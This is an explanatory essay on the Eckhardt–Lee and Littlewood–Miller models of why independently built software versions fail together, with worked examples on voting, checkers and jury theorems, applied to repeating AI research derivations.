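# Why independent derivations fail together on hard questions: the Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models applied to AI research

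## Why derive the same research result more than once?

Design diversity means giving the same problem to two or more teams that work separately and comparing the results. Software engineers adopted it in the 1970s to guard against their own mistakes, and manufacturers have since used it in Airbus flight controls, railway signalling and nuclear reactor protection. In the 1980s Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, worked out mathematically why programs written separately still tend to fail on the same cases. People who use AI agents for research now face a similar problem. They have to decide how much more to believe an answer that several agents each derived than one that a single agent derived.

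Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, trace the old intuition in favour of repetition to the belief that two heads are better than one, as when people trust a complicated piece of arithmetic more once a colleague has separately reached the same answer. They name Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, as probably the first person to advocate using two computers, by which he meant people who calculated.

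In 1821, according to Swade's *Automatic Computation*, Babbage and his friend John Herschel checked astronomical tables that two people had calculated separately. The discrepancies dismayed Babbage, who wished aloud that steam had done the work. The best-known recommendation of "separate and independent computers" comes from Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on science, in an 1834 article for which Babbage supplied most of the technical material. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes it beside an 1837 manuscript in which Babbage proposes that a machine's operator arrange a complicated formula in two or more distinct ways and make a set of cards for each. If the results agree, Babbage wrote, "we may then be quite secure of the accuracy of them all." Lardner, too, thought the check "still more decisive" when the human computers used different methods. Using separate workers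 and using different methods are distinct proposals that need separate treatment.

### Why a copy is not enough

Engineers have long protected machines against wear by fitting a spare. If one pump's bearing gives out, an identical pump beside it is probably still running, because the two bearings wear independently. But a design mistake, such as choosing a bearing too weak for the load, affects both pumps.

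Software does not wear out. It fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or code, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Two copies given the same input in the same conditions will therefore fail together. A second copy can still help when the conditions differ. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled machines and tolerated 82% of the failures that software caused. Many of those failures occurred only in particular states of the operating system and the running programs, and the two machines were seldom in identical states. A second copy does not protect against a mistake that depends only on the input.

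N-version programming was the proposed remedy. A group under Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, began developing it in 1975, at first under the name "redundant programming". Separate teams write N programs, where N is two or more, from the same specification, a document stating what the program must do. A decision procedure compares the programs' outputs as they run.

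Avizienis describes a process in which a coordinating team writes a specification that should state what the program must do and leave each programming team as free as possible in how to do it. The programming teams may not talk to each other. They send written questions to the coordinators, who reply to one team or to all of them. The coordinators keep the correspondence so that if two programs have related faults, someone can look for the "fault leak" that connected them. A leak might be a casual conversation, a flaw in a manual that both teams had read, or a faulty compiler that both had used. The organisers may also require different programming languages or algorithms to make the teams' work differ more.

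All this effort rested on the idea, which the developers called a conjecture, that independent programming would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults". The conjecture was reasonable, but every team worked from the same specification, and Avizienis warned that ambiguities and omissions in it could lead otherwise separate teams to make related mistakes. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that in the early experiments the specification was the major cause of faults shared by several programs.

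Isolation also restricts useful communication. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because the scheme would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

### What it means for a program to have a failure probability

In reliability engineering, a *version* is one independently produced program, and an *input*, also called a "demand", is one case that a program must handle. For software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, one input is the full series of temperatures, pressures and flow rates that the sensors record during one emergency.

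A program that fails on some input will ordinarily fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault, so the chance comes from which input arrives. Let Q(x) be the probability that input x arrives. The *input profile* is the full set of these probabilities, and a version's *failure probability* is the sum of Q(x) over every input on which that version fails. The failure probability therefore depends on both the program and its setting. If the program moves to a plant where the inputs it fails on are more common, its failure probability rises even though its code hasn't changed.

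A system with several versions needs a rule, called *adjudication*, for turning their outputs into a single result. With three versions, the rule can be a majority vote. An acceptance test can check each output and reject the bad ones. In some reactor protection systems, either of two versions can trigger a shutdown. Engineers call this a *1-out-of-2 system*, and it fails to shut the reactor down only if both versions miss the emergency. Simply comparing two outputs is a weaker method, because a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which output to trust.

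A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not they produce the same wrong output. Any coincident failure of both versions causes a 1-out-of-2 system to fail, but a check that simply compares their outputs misses the error only if the wrong outputs match.

### The tempting sum

Suppose that each of two versions fails on one input in 1,000. How often will they fail together? If their failures are independent, the answer is a multiplication:

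1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A third version of the same quality would bring the figure to one in a billion. If failures were truly independent, engineers could make a system as reliable as they liked by adding versions, however unreliable each one was. Littlewood and colleagues call such statements "largely mathematical curiosities", because complete independence rarely, if ever, occurs in practice, even in hardware.

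Multiplying failure probabilities was tempting because demonstrating high reliability directly takes so many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident a program fails no more than once in 1,000 inputs, testers must see it handle about 4,600 representative inputs without failure. For once in 10,000, they need 46,000. The number grows proportionally, so one in a million would take about 4.6 million failure-free tests. If two versions failed independently, testers could instead test each one 4,600 times, multiply the results, and claim the same one-in-a-million reliability for the pair.

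The failure probabilities of two versions do not determine how often both fail on the same input. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and versions A and B each fail on 1,000 of them. If they fail on the same 1,000, both fail together once in 1,000 inputs, and a 1-out-of-2 system gains nothing from B. If they have no failures in common, they never fail together. Their failures are independent if they share exactly one failing input, because B then fails on one in 1,000 of the inputs where A fails, the same rate as on the other inputs.

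In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given that":

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

For any two versions, the probability that both fail is P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails). Multiplying their separate failure rates replaces the last term with P(B fails), which assumes that A's failure carries no information about B. Suppose each version fails on one in 1,000 inputs, and B fails on one in ten of the inputs that defeat A. Both then fail on one input in 10,000. That is a tenth of the failure rate of either version alone, but 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

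Bishop calls failure independence a much stronger assumption than the idea that separate teams will make different mistakes. In *Research on Diversity and Software Fault Tolerance at the CSR*, researchers at the Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's, University of London, write that two channels that each fail once in 1,000 cannot be expected to make a system that fails once in a million. Experiments support this, the best known by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, as does a proof that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Littlewood and colleagues still expect a 1-out-of-2 system with different versions to be substantially more reliable than one with two copies of the same program, but they deny that anyone can calculate the size of the gain by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

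### Two meanings of "independent"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "independent". When the early advocates of N-version programming said that teams worked independently, they mostly meant that the teams did not communicate, which a project manager can at least try to arrange. But keeping teams apart does not ensure that their versions fail independently in the statistical sense, where learning that one version has failed does not change the probability that the other fails.

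Littlewood and colleagues complain of the "profligate" use of the word "independence" in writing about diversity. In their account, the early practitioners seem to have assumed that they could reasonably expect failures to be statistically independent if the development efforts were separate enough.

Human computers had supplied counterexamples well over a century earlier. Gaspard de Prony, who ran the calculation of a vast set of French mathematical tables, had two or more people compute each number separately. On many occasions, three or more of them returned the same wrong number. Two people working separately on the Astronomical Society's star catalogue also got the same wrong position for the star χ Cephei, agreeing in every figure. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error, recomputed the position, and at first got the same wrong number. Presumably something in the calculation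 made that particular mistake likely even when people worked separately.

The value of a second derivation depends on the difference between these two meanings. A second attempt adds nearly all the benefit that the multiplication implies if separate workers go wrong for unrelated reasons. It adds less if they go wrong on the same cases, and in the extreme case it adds nothing.

### The case for repeating research

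AI agents now produce research results faster than people can check them, and some of those results concern the safety of AI itself. Having several agents derive the same result is a check that takes mainly computing time, and a person need look closely only where the answers disagree. In the terms above, each attempt is a version, the research question is an input, and comparing the answers is a form of adjudication. The first kind of independence is easy to arrange, since an agent can start afresh with no access to what the others have written. This does not guarantee the second kind, because the agents may have learned from much the same material and they all face the same difficulties in the question. The theories describe human programmers writing software, so applying them to AI agents doing research is an inference that may not hold. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming*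 (2026) offers an early guess that programs different language models write to the same specification will show some of the patterns of human-written code. If the same is true of research, repeating a derivation is useful only to the extent that the attempts tend to fail on different questions.

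## Why do independently built versions fail on the same inputs?

People who work separately can still make mistakes in the same places, because some parts of a job are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA's Langley Research Center modeled this mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a memorandum from January 1985. They proved that unless every input is equally hard, even versions built by perfectly isolated teams will, on average, fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would give. A journal version, *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*, followed in December.

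### Two random draws

One of the model's two sources of chance is the input, which is drawn from the input profile Q(x). Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs are independent of one another and that the profile stays the same over time.

Before a team starts work, nobody knows which version of the program it will write or which faults that version will contain. Littlewood and colleagues describe writing a program as a draw from the population of all programs anyone could write. Each program has some probability of being written by a team working from the specification, and that probability is zero for programs that don't address the problem at all. Eckhardt and Lee suggest two ways to picture the population: as the output of a real population of programmers, or as the programs that would accumulate if someone ran the same project a very large number of times.

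Before a team writes its version, we can only give a probability that it will fail on a given input. The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the probability that a version drawn at random from a given production process fails on input x. Eckhardt and Lee call it the intensity of coincident errors. If θ(x) is 0.3 and the process were repeated many times, about 30% of the resulting versions would fail on x.

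Difficulty in this sense depends on the development process as well as the input. Teams with different tools or training would tend to write different programs and might find different inputs hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) later added this possibility to the model.

Eckhardt and Lee define "independently designed" versions as separate random draws from the same population, so for any given input, knowing that one version failed doesn't help predict whether another did. This property is called *conditional independence*. The assumption is generous to separate development because it rules out any leak of mistakes between the teams. Littlewood and colleagues remark that advocates of design diversity might regard it as an ideal that no real project could reach. Any dependence in the model's results must therefore come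 from something other than contact between the teams.

### From one version to two

Write E[θ] for the average difficulty, with each input weighted by its probability of arriving:

E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x)

This is the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on a randomly drawn input, or equivalently the average failure probability of a single version.

Now draw two versions and hold the input fixed at x. Each version fails with probability θ(x). Because of conditional independence, multiplication is legitimate here, and both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that might arrive gives

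P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ²]

The tempting sum from the previous section does these two steps in the opposite order. It averages the difficulty first and squares the result, which gives E[θ]². The order matters because the squares of unequal numbers average out to more than the square of their average. The numbers 1 and 3, for example, average 2, whose square is 4, but their squares are 1 and 9, which average 5. The gap between the two results is the variance, a standard measure of how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average:

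Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]²

Substituting this into the formula for joint failure gives the central result:

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the figure an engineer would get by assuming independence. It is too low by exactly the variance of difficulty across inputs, and since a variance can't be negative, the figure is never too high.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two similar coins. Someone tosses both coins under one of two conditions, each equally likely. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under the other with probability 0.6. Either coin on its own lands tails half the time, so independence would make two tails come up with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual probability is

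0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26

The coins do not influence each other, and under either condition alone their tosses are independent. They come up tails together slightly more often than independent coins would because the same condition applies to both. The excess of 0.01 is the variance of the probability of tails, because 0.4 and 0.6 each lie 0.1 from their average, and 0.1² is 0.01.

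The excess is limited because two versions cannot fail together more often, on average, than a single version fails. θ(x) is a probability, so θ(x)² is never larger than θ(x). The two failure rates are equal if every input makes either all possible versions fail or none of them. A second version then adds no reliability, however carefully the manager keeps the teams apart.

### One failure is evidence that the input was hard

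The same algebra gives the chance that the second version fails once the first has failed. Dividing the probability of joint failure by the probability that the first version fails leaves

P(second fails | first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

The second version fails with probability E[θ] if we don't know whether the first failed. Learning that the first failed raises that probability by Var(θ)/E[θ], even though the versions were built independently.

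The rise occurs because the first version's failure is evidence that the input is hard. Littlewood and colleagues write that an observer who sees the first version fail concludes that "it is probably a difficult demand". Hard inputs cause more failures than easy ones, so they make up a larger share of the inputs on which the first version failed than of inputs in general. The probability that the input was x changes from Q(x) to Q(x)θ(x)/E[θ]. An input of twice the average difficulty becomes twice as probable, and an input that no version gets wrong has probability zero. The second version therefore runs on an input from this harder mix.

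For an observer who already knows which input arrived and how hard it is, the second version's chance of failure is θ(x) whether or not the first version failed. Two versions can therefore fail independently on every input and still have dependent failures over the whole run of inputs.

An experiment with AI models shows the distinction. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) used eight language models as classifiers, asking each one 100 times to sort each of 20 prompts from a safety dataset into one of two categories. Within a single prompt, one classifier's answer barely helped predict another's. The average correlations between pairs lay between −0.10 and 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. When the researchers pooled the answers to all 20 prompts, the correlations reached 0.69. They also tested whether all eight classifiers answered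 independently on each prompt, and rejected independence on only one of the 20, as often as expected by chance.

Both calculations used the same runs, and pooling them only let the prompt vary. The correlations are between the classifiers' answers, not their errors, so some of the 0.69 comes from classifiers that were right together. The figure shows how conditional independence and overall correlation can coexist, but it doesn't measure how often the classifiers failed together.

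### When would failures be independent?

Two versions fail independently only if Var(θ) is zero, which means θ(x) is the same for all inputs, except possibly those with zero probability. Eckhardt and Lee state as a theorem that any number of versions fail independently if and only if θ(x) is constant in this sense. If θ is constant, the probability that any group of versions fails together is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Conversely, if all the versions fail independently, then so do any two of them, so θ must be constant by the two-version result.

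Eckhardt and Lee thought that inputs were unlikely to be equally difficult in most applications. Suppose that every version handles most inputs correctly, while a small percentage of versions fail on the small portion that remains. We would hope for roughly this pattern from competent programmers, and it is enough to rule out independent failures.

They added that people who multiply average failure probabilities are assuming constant difficulty, whether or not they realise it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) still use this assumption as a baseline in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, where they calculate how many tests two programs should both fail if their failures were independent. If one program fails 10 tests out of 100 and the other fails 20, the expected overlap is 10 × 20 / 100, or two tests. The formula treats every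 test as equally likely to cause a failure. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that real tests differ in difficulty, and analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately to reduce the effect. An overlap larger than two would not show that the programs had influenced each other, because varied difficulty would also produce it.

Independently built versions can fail together far more often than they would by chance, even when no input causes most of them to fail. Eckhardt and Lee warn against assuming that easy inputs produce independent failures and hard inputs produce dependent ones, and one of their made-up distributions shows why. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. A single version fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about 4 in 100 million inputs,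 but putting the distribution into the formula gives about 6 in a million, roughly 145 times as many. Once the first version has failed, the chance that the second fails rises from 0.02% to about 3%.

At the opposite extreme, if exactly 60% of versions failed on every input, the software would be useless, but the failures would be independent, because two versions would both fail on 36% of inputs (0.6 × 0.6). One version's failure would not be evidence that an input was harder than the others, since all inputs would be equally hard.

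### An example with five inputs

Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A team produces program 1 with probability 0.1, program 2 with probability 0.2, program 3 with probability 0.4 and program 4 with probability 0.3.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arriving, Q(x) | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
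| Program 1 (probability 0.1) | correct | fails | correct | fails | correct |
| Program 2 (probability 0.2) | correct | correct | fails | fails | correct |
| Program 3 (probability 0.4) | correct | correct | fails | fails | correct |
| Program 4 (probability 0.3) | correct | correct | correct | correct | fails |
| Difficulty, θ(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The difficulty θ(x) of an input x is the total probability of the programs that fail on it. Programs 2 and 3 fail on x₃, so θ(x₃) is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Averaging the difficulties, weighted by the probability of each input, gives 0.0058, the probability that a single version fails. Averaging the squared difficulties with the same weights gives 0.0037, the probability that both versions in a pair fail. Multiplying the single-version probabilities, as if the two versions failed independently, would give 0.0058², or 0.0000336.

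Adding a second version therefore cuts the failure probability by a little over a third. If the versions failed independently, it would fall by a factor of more than 170. About 98.5% of the joint failures happen on x₃ and x₄, which together make up less than 1% of the inputs that arrive.

The figure of 0.0037 is an average over the pairs a manager might get. Program 4 shares no failing inputs with the others, so if one team writes it and the other writes something else, which happens with probability 0.42, the two versions never fail together. With probability 0.36, each team writes program 2 or 3, which fail on exactly the same inputs. Such a pair fails with probability 0.0085, which is worse than the average single version. The remaining pairs have failure probabilities in between, and averaging over all pairs gives 0.0037 again. Littlewood and Miller call this a "precise duality" in the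 model, because the choice of programs and the choice of inputs have symmetric roles and the calculation can start from either.

The theorem describes the average over many runs of the whole process of commissioning versions, so a single pair that never fails together is not evidence against it. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular versions may fail on entirely separate sets of inputs, even if every input is equally hard for the population of versions as a whole. They compare this to tossing a coin twice and getting two heads, which would not justify calling the coin biased.

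The manager of a real project has only one pair of programs and usually cannot know which sort it is. The manager cannot work this out from the model either, because estimating θ(x) for even one input would require commissioning many independent programs and running them all on it. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the model explains why failures coincide but cannot predict the reliability of a particular pair, which engineers still have to measure.

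### No shared misunderstanding is needed

Eckhardt and Lee's derivation assumes nothing about specifications or about why any version fails. They count errors as coincident even when different faults cause them, and they left the search for causes to later work. Some recent descriptions nonetheless turn the model into a claim about specifications. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) traces the result to specifications being finite and sometimes ambiguous, so that programmers with similar training misread them in the same way. This can happen. An ambiguous paragraph would raise θ(x) on the inputs it governs, and the variance would rise with it.

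If ambiguity in the specification fully explained shared failures, a perfect specification would make failures independent. Under the theorem, it does so only if it also leaves every input equally hard to handle. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) more accurately attributes the dependence to inputs that are difficult for everyone. It applies the same reasoning to one AI model that writes software and another that checks it. Flaws get past the pair more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict if the checker tends to miss flaws in the same cases where the writer tends to make them.

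Evidence from real programs supports the broader reading. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors led to correlated failures. They inferred that some inputs are special cases that make several parts of the solution difficult, so one programmer might make a mistake in one part and another programmer in a different part.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, examined the faults in 20 programs that separate teams had written for NASA. The programs had to calculate acceleration from a set of motion sensors, some of which might be faulty. Walker and Caglayan called two errors conceptually related if they arose from the same or similar misconceptions. They traced the correlated failures of 14 pairs of programs to related errors. They also listed 17 pairs whose errors were unrelated but still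 caused coincident failures.

In their explanation of some of these cases, two teams had apparently assumed that an arrow of length one keeps its length when converted to axes that are not at right angles. Another team had apparently assumed that an arrow's components stay the same after a small rotation, and a fourth had miscalculated the threshold for a test. These mistakes are different, but they all tend to cause failures when the misalignment angles in the input are large or the permitted tolerance is small, so the programs fail on overlapping sets of inputs.

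Conversely, two programs contained the same oversight but failed on entirely separate inputs. Neither correctly set its best estimate of the acceleration when the system as a whole had failed, but each reached the faulty code in different circumstances. A common misconception was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for failing together. It was still an important cause, as the 14 pairs show, although deciding which misconceptions count as "similar" takes some judgement. Walker and Caglayan concluded that eliminating related errors would not be enough to make the failures independent.

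The structure of the task can make failures dependent even when the underlying mistakes are completely independent. Bishop describes programs that output "yes" or "no", where "yes" is correct if any one of several conditions holds. Suppose two programs each have a fault that sometimes makes them wrongly report an unrelated condition as true. If some other condition really is true, "yes" is still the correct output and the error is hidden. Both programs' errors therefore reach the output only on the same inputs, those where all the conditions are false.

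Let P₀ be the probability of that situation, and let the internal errors occur independently at rates a and b. The programs then visibly fail at rates aP₀ and bP₀, and they fail together at rate abP₀. If the visible failures were independent, the programs would fail together at rate abP₀², so the actual rate is 1/P₀ times as high. If all the conditions are false on one input in 20, the factor is 20. Here the inputs differ in difficulty only because some of them hide mistakes.

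### Routine and frontier questions

If the inference from software to research holds, the same formulas describe repeated attempts at research questions. The numbers that follow are invented, and nobody has measured these rates. Suppose that 90% of the questions put to a group of AI agents are routine, with θ = 0.02, and that 10% are frontier questions, with θ = 0.7. A randomly chosen attempt then gets 2% of routine questions wrong and 70% of frontier questions wrong. Its average failure probability is

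0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.088

Two attempts at the same question both fail with probability

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.0494

If failures were independent, two attempts would both fail with probability 0.088², or 0.0077. They fail together more than six times as often as that. After one attempt fails, a second attempt at the same question has a 56% chance of failing, compared with the overall error rate of 8.8%.

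The calculation is easier to follow with counts. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 questions.

| | Routine | Frontier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| First attempt wrong | 180 | 700 | 880 |
| Both attempts wrong | 3.6 | 490 | 493.6 |

On routine questions, a second attempt is a powerful safeguard because it fails on only one in 50 of the questions the first attempt got wrong. On frontier questions, it fails on seven in ten of them. The overall failure rate of 8.8% describes neither group, and squaring it to estimate how often both attempts fail greatly overstates how much a second attempt helps on frontier questions.

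A failed attempt is strong evidence that a question is hard. Before any attempt, a question has a 10% chance of being a frontier question. After one failure, the chance is 700 out of 880, or about 80%, and after two it is 490 out of 493.6, or about 99%. A correct first answer lowers the chance to 300 out of 9,120, or about 3%. A second attempt at one of those 9,120 questions fails 4.2% of the time.

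For someone who knows from the start that a question belongs to the frontier group, each attempt has a 70% chance of failing whatever happened to the others, because the example makes all frontier questions equally hard. Real frontier questions would surely differ in difficulty, and the same mathematics would then apply within the group. If half of them had θ = 0.5 and half had θ = 0.9, a single attempt would still fail on 70% of them, but two attempts would both fail on 53% instead of 49%.

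## Do more versions help when the input is hard?

In the two-class example, two attempts at a frontier question both fail about half the time. Whether more attempts would help depends on how the final answer is chosen. If someone can reliably recognise a right answer, extra attempts always help. If a majority vote decides, extra attempts help on questions that most attempts get right and hurt on questions that most get wrong.

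### A checker and a vote

Take a single input with difficulty θ, and imagine a perfect checker that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. A system of N versions then fails only if all N are wrong. Versions fail independently once the input is fixed, so the probability of this is

θ^N

For a frontier question with θ = 0.7, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.34 with three attempts and below 0.01 with thirteen. Even if only one attempt in 100 succeeds, 459 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one right answer. Repetition is useless only if θ = 1, when no attempt succeeds.

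Now suppose there is no checker, the question has only two possible answers, and a majority vote among an odd number of versions decides. The vote goes wrong if more than half the versions are wrong:

h(θ; N) = Σ C(N, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(N−k), summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N versions fail. For three versions the formula reduces to 3θ² − 2θ³. The table compares a vote at three levels of difficulty with a perfect checker at the hardest level.

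| Versions | Vote fails, θ = 0.3 | Vote fails, θ = 0.5 | Vote fails, θ = 0.7 | Checker fails, θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.500 | 0.784 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.500 | 0.837 | 0.168 |
| 15 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.005 |

As the number of versions grows, the share of wrong versions settles close to θ. A majority vote becomes almost certainly right if θ is below one half and almost certainly wrong if θ is above it. At exactly one half, it remains a coin toss. When θ is close to one half, the vote needs many versions to become reliably right or wrong. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) estimates that if each attempt is right 55% of the time, a vote needs about 1,400 attempts to reduce its failure probability to one in 1,000.

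The formula θ^N is just as sensitive to its assumption that the checker is perfect. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and someone keeps trying until it accepts an answer. Aksu shows that acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of those two rates, which here is 4. On a frontier question, the odds rise from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, so an accepted answer is right 63% of the time. Allowing a thousand attempts makes the checker more likely to accept something but doesn't change that figure.

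A second, equally good checker whose mistakes are independent of the first's would raise the figure to 87%. Past a certain point, then, improving the checking helps more than adding attempts. θ^N applies in full only when the checker cannot accept a wrong answer, as with a sound formal proof verifier.

### When there are many possible answers

Under *plurality voting*, the most common answer wins. A research question may have dozens of possible answers, so the winner can have far less than half the votes. With enough votes, the right answer wins if attempts produce it more often than any single wrong answer, even if most attempts are wrong.

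If m wrong answers are equally likely, the threshold for θ rises from one half to m/(m + 1). It is 0.75 with three wrong answers, as on a four-option test, and 0.9 with nine. Wrong answers are rarely spread so evenly, and the threshold falls back toward one half as they concentrate on fewer options. On a frontier question with θ = 0.7, the right answer gets 30% of the votes on average. With enough attempts, it loses if one wrong answer gets more than 30% of all votes, which is about 43% of the wrong ones. The threshold can't fall below one half, because an answer with more than half the votes wins however the rest are split.

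*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 answers, eight of them right. If the 12 wrong answers are all the same, a vote among nine answers drawn at random is right 20.5% of the time. If they are all different, the vote is right 97.8% of the time. A log that recorded only which answers were right would be identical in the two cases.

In *self-consistency*, a common technique, one language model answers a question many times and the most common answer wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the technique's accuracy as improving steadily with the number of answers, and reports that 40 answers raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The guide also explains that voting can succeed when only 30% of answers are right, provided the wrong ones are diverse. That condition undermines the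 claim of steady improvement, because if the wrong answers coincide on such a question, more votes make the result worse.

### How many versions would software need?

A real workload mixes inputs of different difficulty, so the failure probability of a voting system is the average of h(θ; N) over the input profile. Eckhardt and Lee calculated this average for several made-up distributions of difficulty. They counted the system as failed whenever more than half its versions were wrong, even if the wrong outputs differed. They reasoned that in a critical application, such as flight control, nobody could be relied on to take over in time.

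In the distribution from the previous section, a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than 10% of versions fail. Since every input is far below the threshold, adding versions always helps, but by much less than it would if failures were independent. Five versions reduce the failure probability by a factor of roughly 90, while independence would predict a factor of more than 100,000. To get below one failure in a billion, the system needs 17 versions, compared with five under independence.

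The hardest inputs largely determine how many versions are necessary, even if those inputs are very rare. In another pair of examples, single versions are much more reliable. If 5% of versions fail on the hardest inputs and the average failure probability is 5 in 10 million, nine versions are enough to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion. If 15% fail on the hardest inputs and the average is 5.5 in a million, 21 versions are needed. Versions in this last example are on average nearly 40 times as reliable as those in the 17-version case, but the system needs four more of them because a larger share fail on its hardest inputs.

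In none of these cases does any input defeat half the versions. Where some do, voting has a floor. As N grows, the vote comes out right on every input with θ below one half and wrong on every input with θ above it, so the failure probability tends to

Q(inputs with θ above ½) + ½ Q(inputs with θ exactly ½)

where Q is the probability that such an input arrives. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which this limit is 5 in a million. Voting is still better than relying on one version there, but no number of versions can take the system below that figure.

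In another example, the failure probability falls until there are seven versions and then rises, because adding versions has two opposite effects. It removes failures on the easier inputs, quickly at first, until few remain. It also adds failures on inputs somewhat above the threshold, where the failure probability rises slowly but keeps rising. Beyond seven versions, adding more creates more failures than it removes, although even a very large number of versions is still better than one.

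Voting can also be less reliable than using a single version. Suppose every program is right on all inputs except a small set, on which 60% of programs fail. There are no failures on easier inputs for voting to remove, so each additional pair of versions raises the overall probability of failure. Eckhardt and Lee thought this case "perhaps highly unlikely" for software. They also constructed a mixture of inputs in which adding versions helps at first but eventually makes voting less reliable than a single version.

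Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is on average no worse than a single version if, for any given distance from one half, inputs are at least as likely to have a failure probability θ that far below one half as that far above it. For example, inputs with θ = 0.3 must be at least as common as inputs with θ = 0.7. The condition holds whenever no input has θ above one half. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a workload that breaks it may still benefit from voting. If failures were independent, an average failure probability below one half would be enough, but when difficulty varies between inputs, voting can do worse than a single version even if the average is low.

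### Voting on routine and frontier questions

The two-class example does not meet the condition, because 10% of its questions have θ = 0.7 and none have θ = 0.3. The figures below are again calculated from invented difficulties, with only one possible wrong answer per question.

| Attempts | Vote wrong, routine | Vote wrong, frontier | Vote wrong, all questions | Perfect checker fails, all questions |
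|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.700 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.784 | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.00008 | 0.837 | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 0.000005 | 0.874 | 0.087 | 0.008 |
| 9 | under 0.000001 | 0.901 | 0.090 | 0.004 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0 |

A vote is most reliable with three attempts. With nine, it is already less reliable than a single attempt, and as more are added its failure probability approaches 0.10, the proportion of frontier questions. If the attempts failed independently, the failure probability would be 0.022 with three attempts and 0.0005 with nine.

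Even in the best case, voting makes answers to the hardest questions less reliable. Going from one attempt to three reduces the overall failure rate from 8.8% to 7.9%, but all of that improvement comes from routine questions. On frontier questions, the failure rate rises from 70% to 78%. A research group that tracked only its overall accuracy would miss this increase and conclude that voting worked.

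The result depends on the assumed numbers. If the frontier questions were split evenly between θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.9, as in the previous section's variation, the vote's failure rate would approach 7.5% as versions were added. This is better than a single attempt, because the vote would be right half the time on the θ = 0.5 questions. Whether voting beats a single attempt depends on how the hard questions are distributed around the threshold, which can't be determined from the average failure rate alone.

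### The same limit in jury theorems

Political philosophers found the same limit while studying voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet argued that if the members of a group vote independently, and each is more likely than not to choose the better of two options, a larger group is more likely to choose correctly and a very large one is almost certain to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, such results are the technical core of arguments that democracies tend to make good decisions.

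If each voter is right with probability 0.51, Condorcet's theorem makes a majority of 100,000 voters right with probability 0.99999999987. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this result implausible and blame the assumption of independence. In their example, a government asks a panel of economists at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from conferring. The economists still see the same published figures and rely on many of the same theories. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will be wrong together.

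Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that voters are conditionally independent given the problem, where "the problem" includes everything that influences more than one voter. They also let a voter's competence vary from problem to problem, and competence on a problem is 1 − θ.

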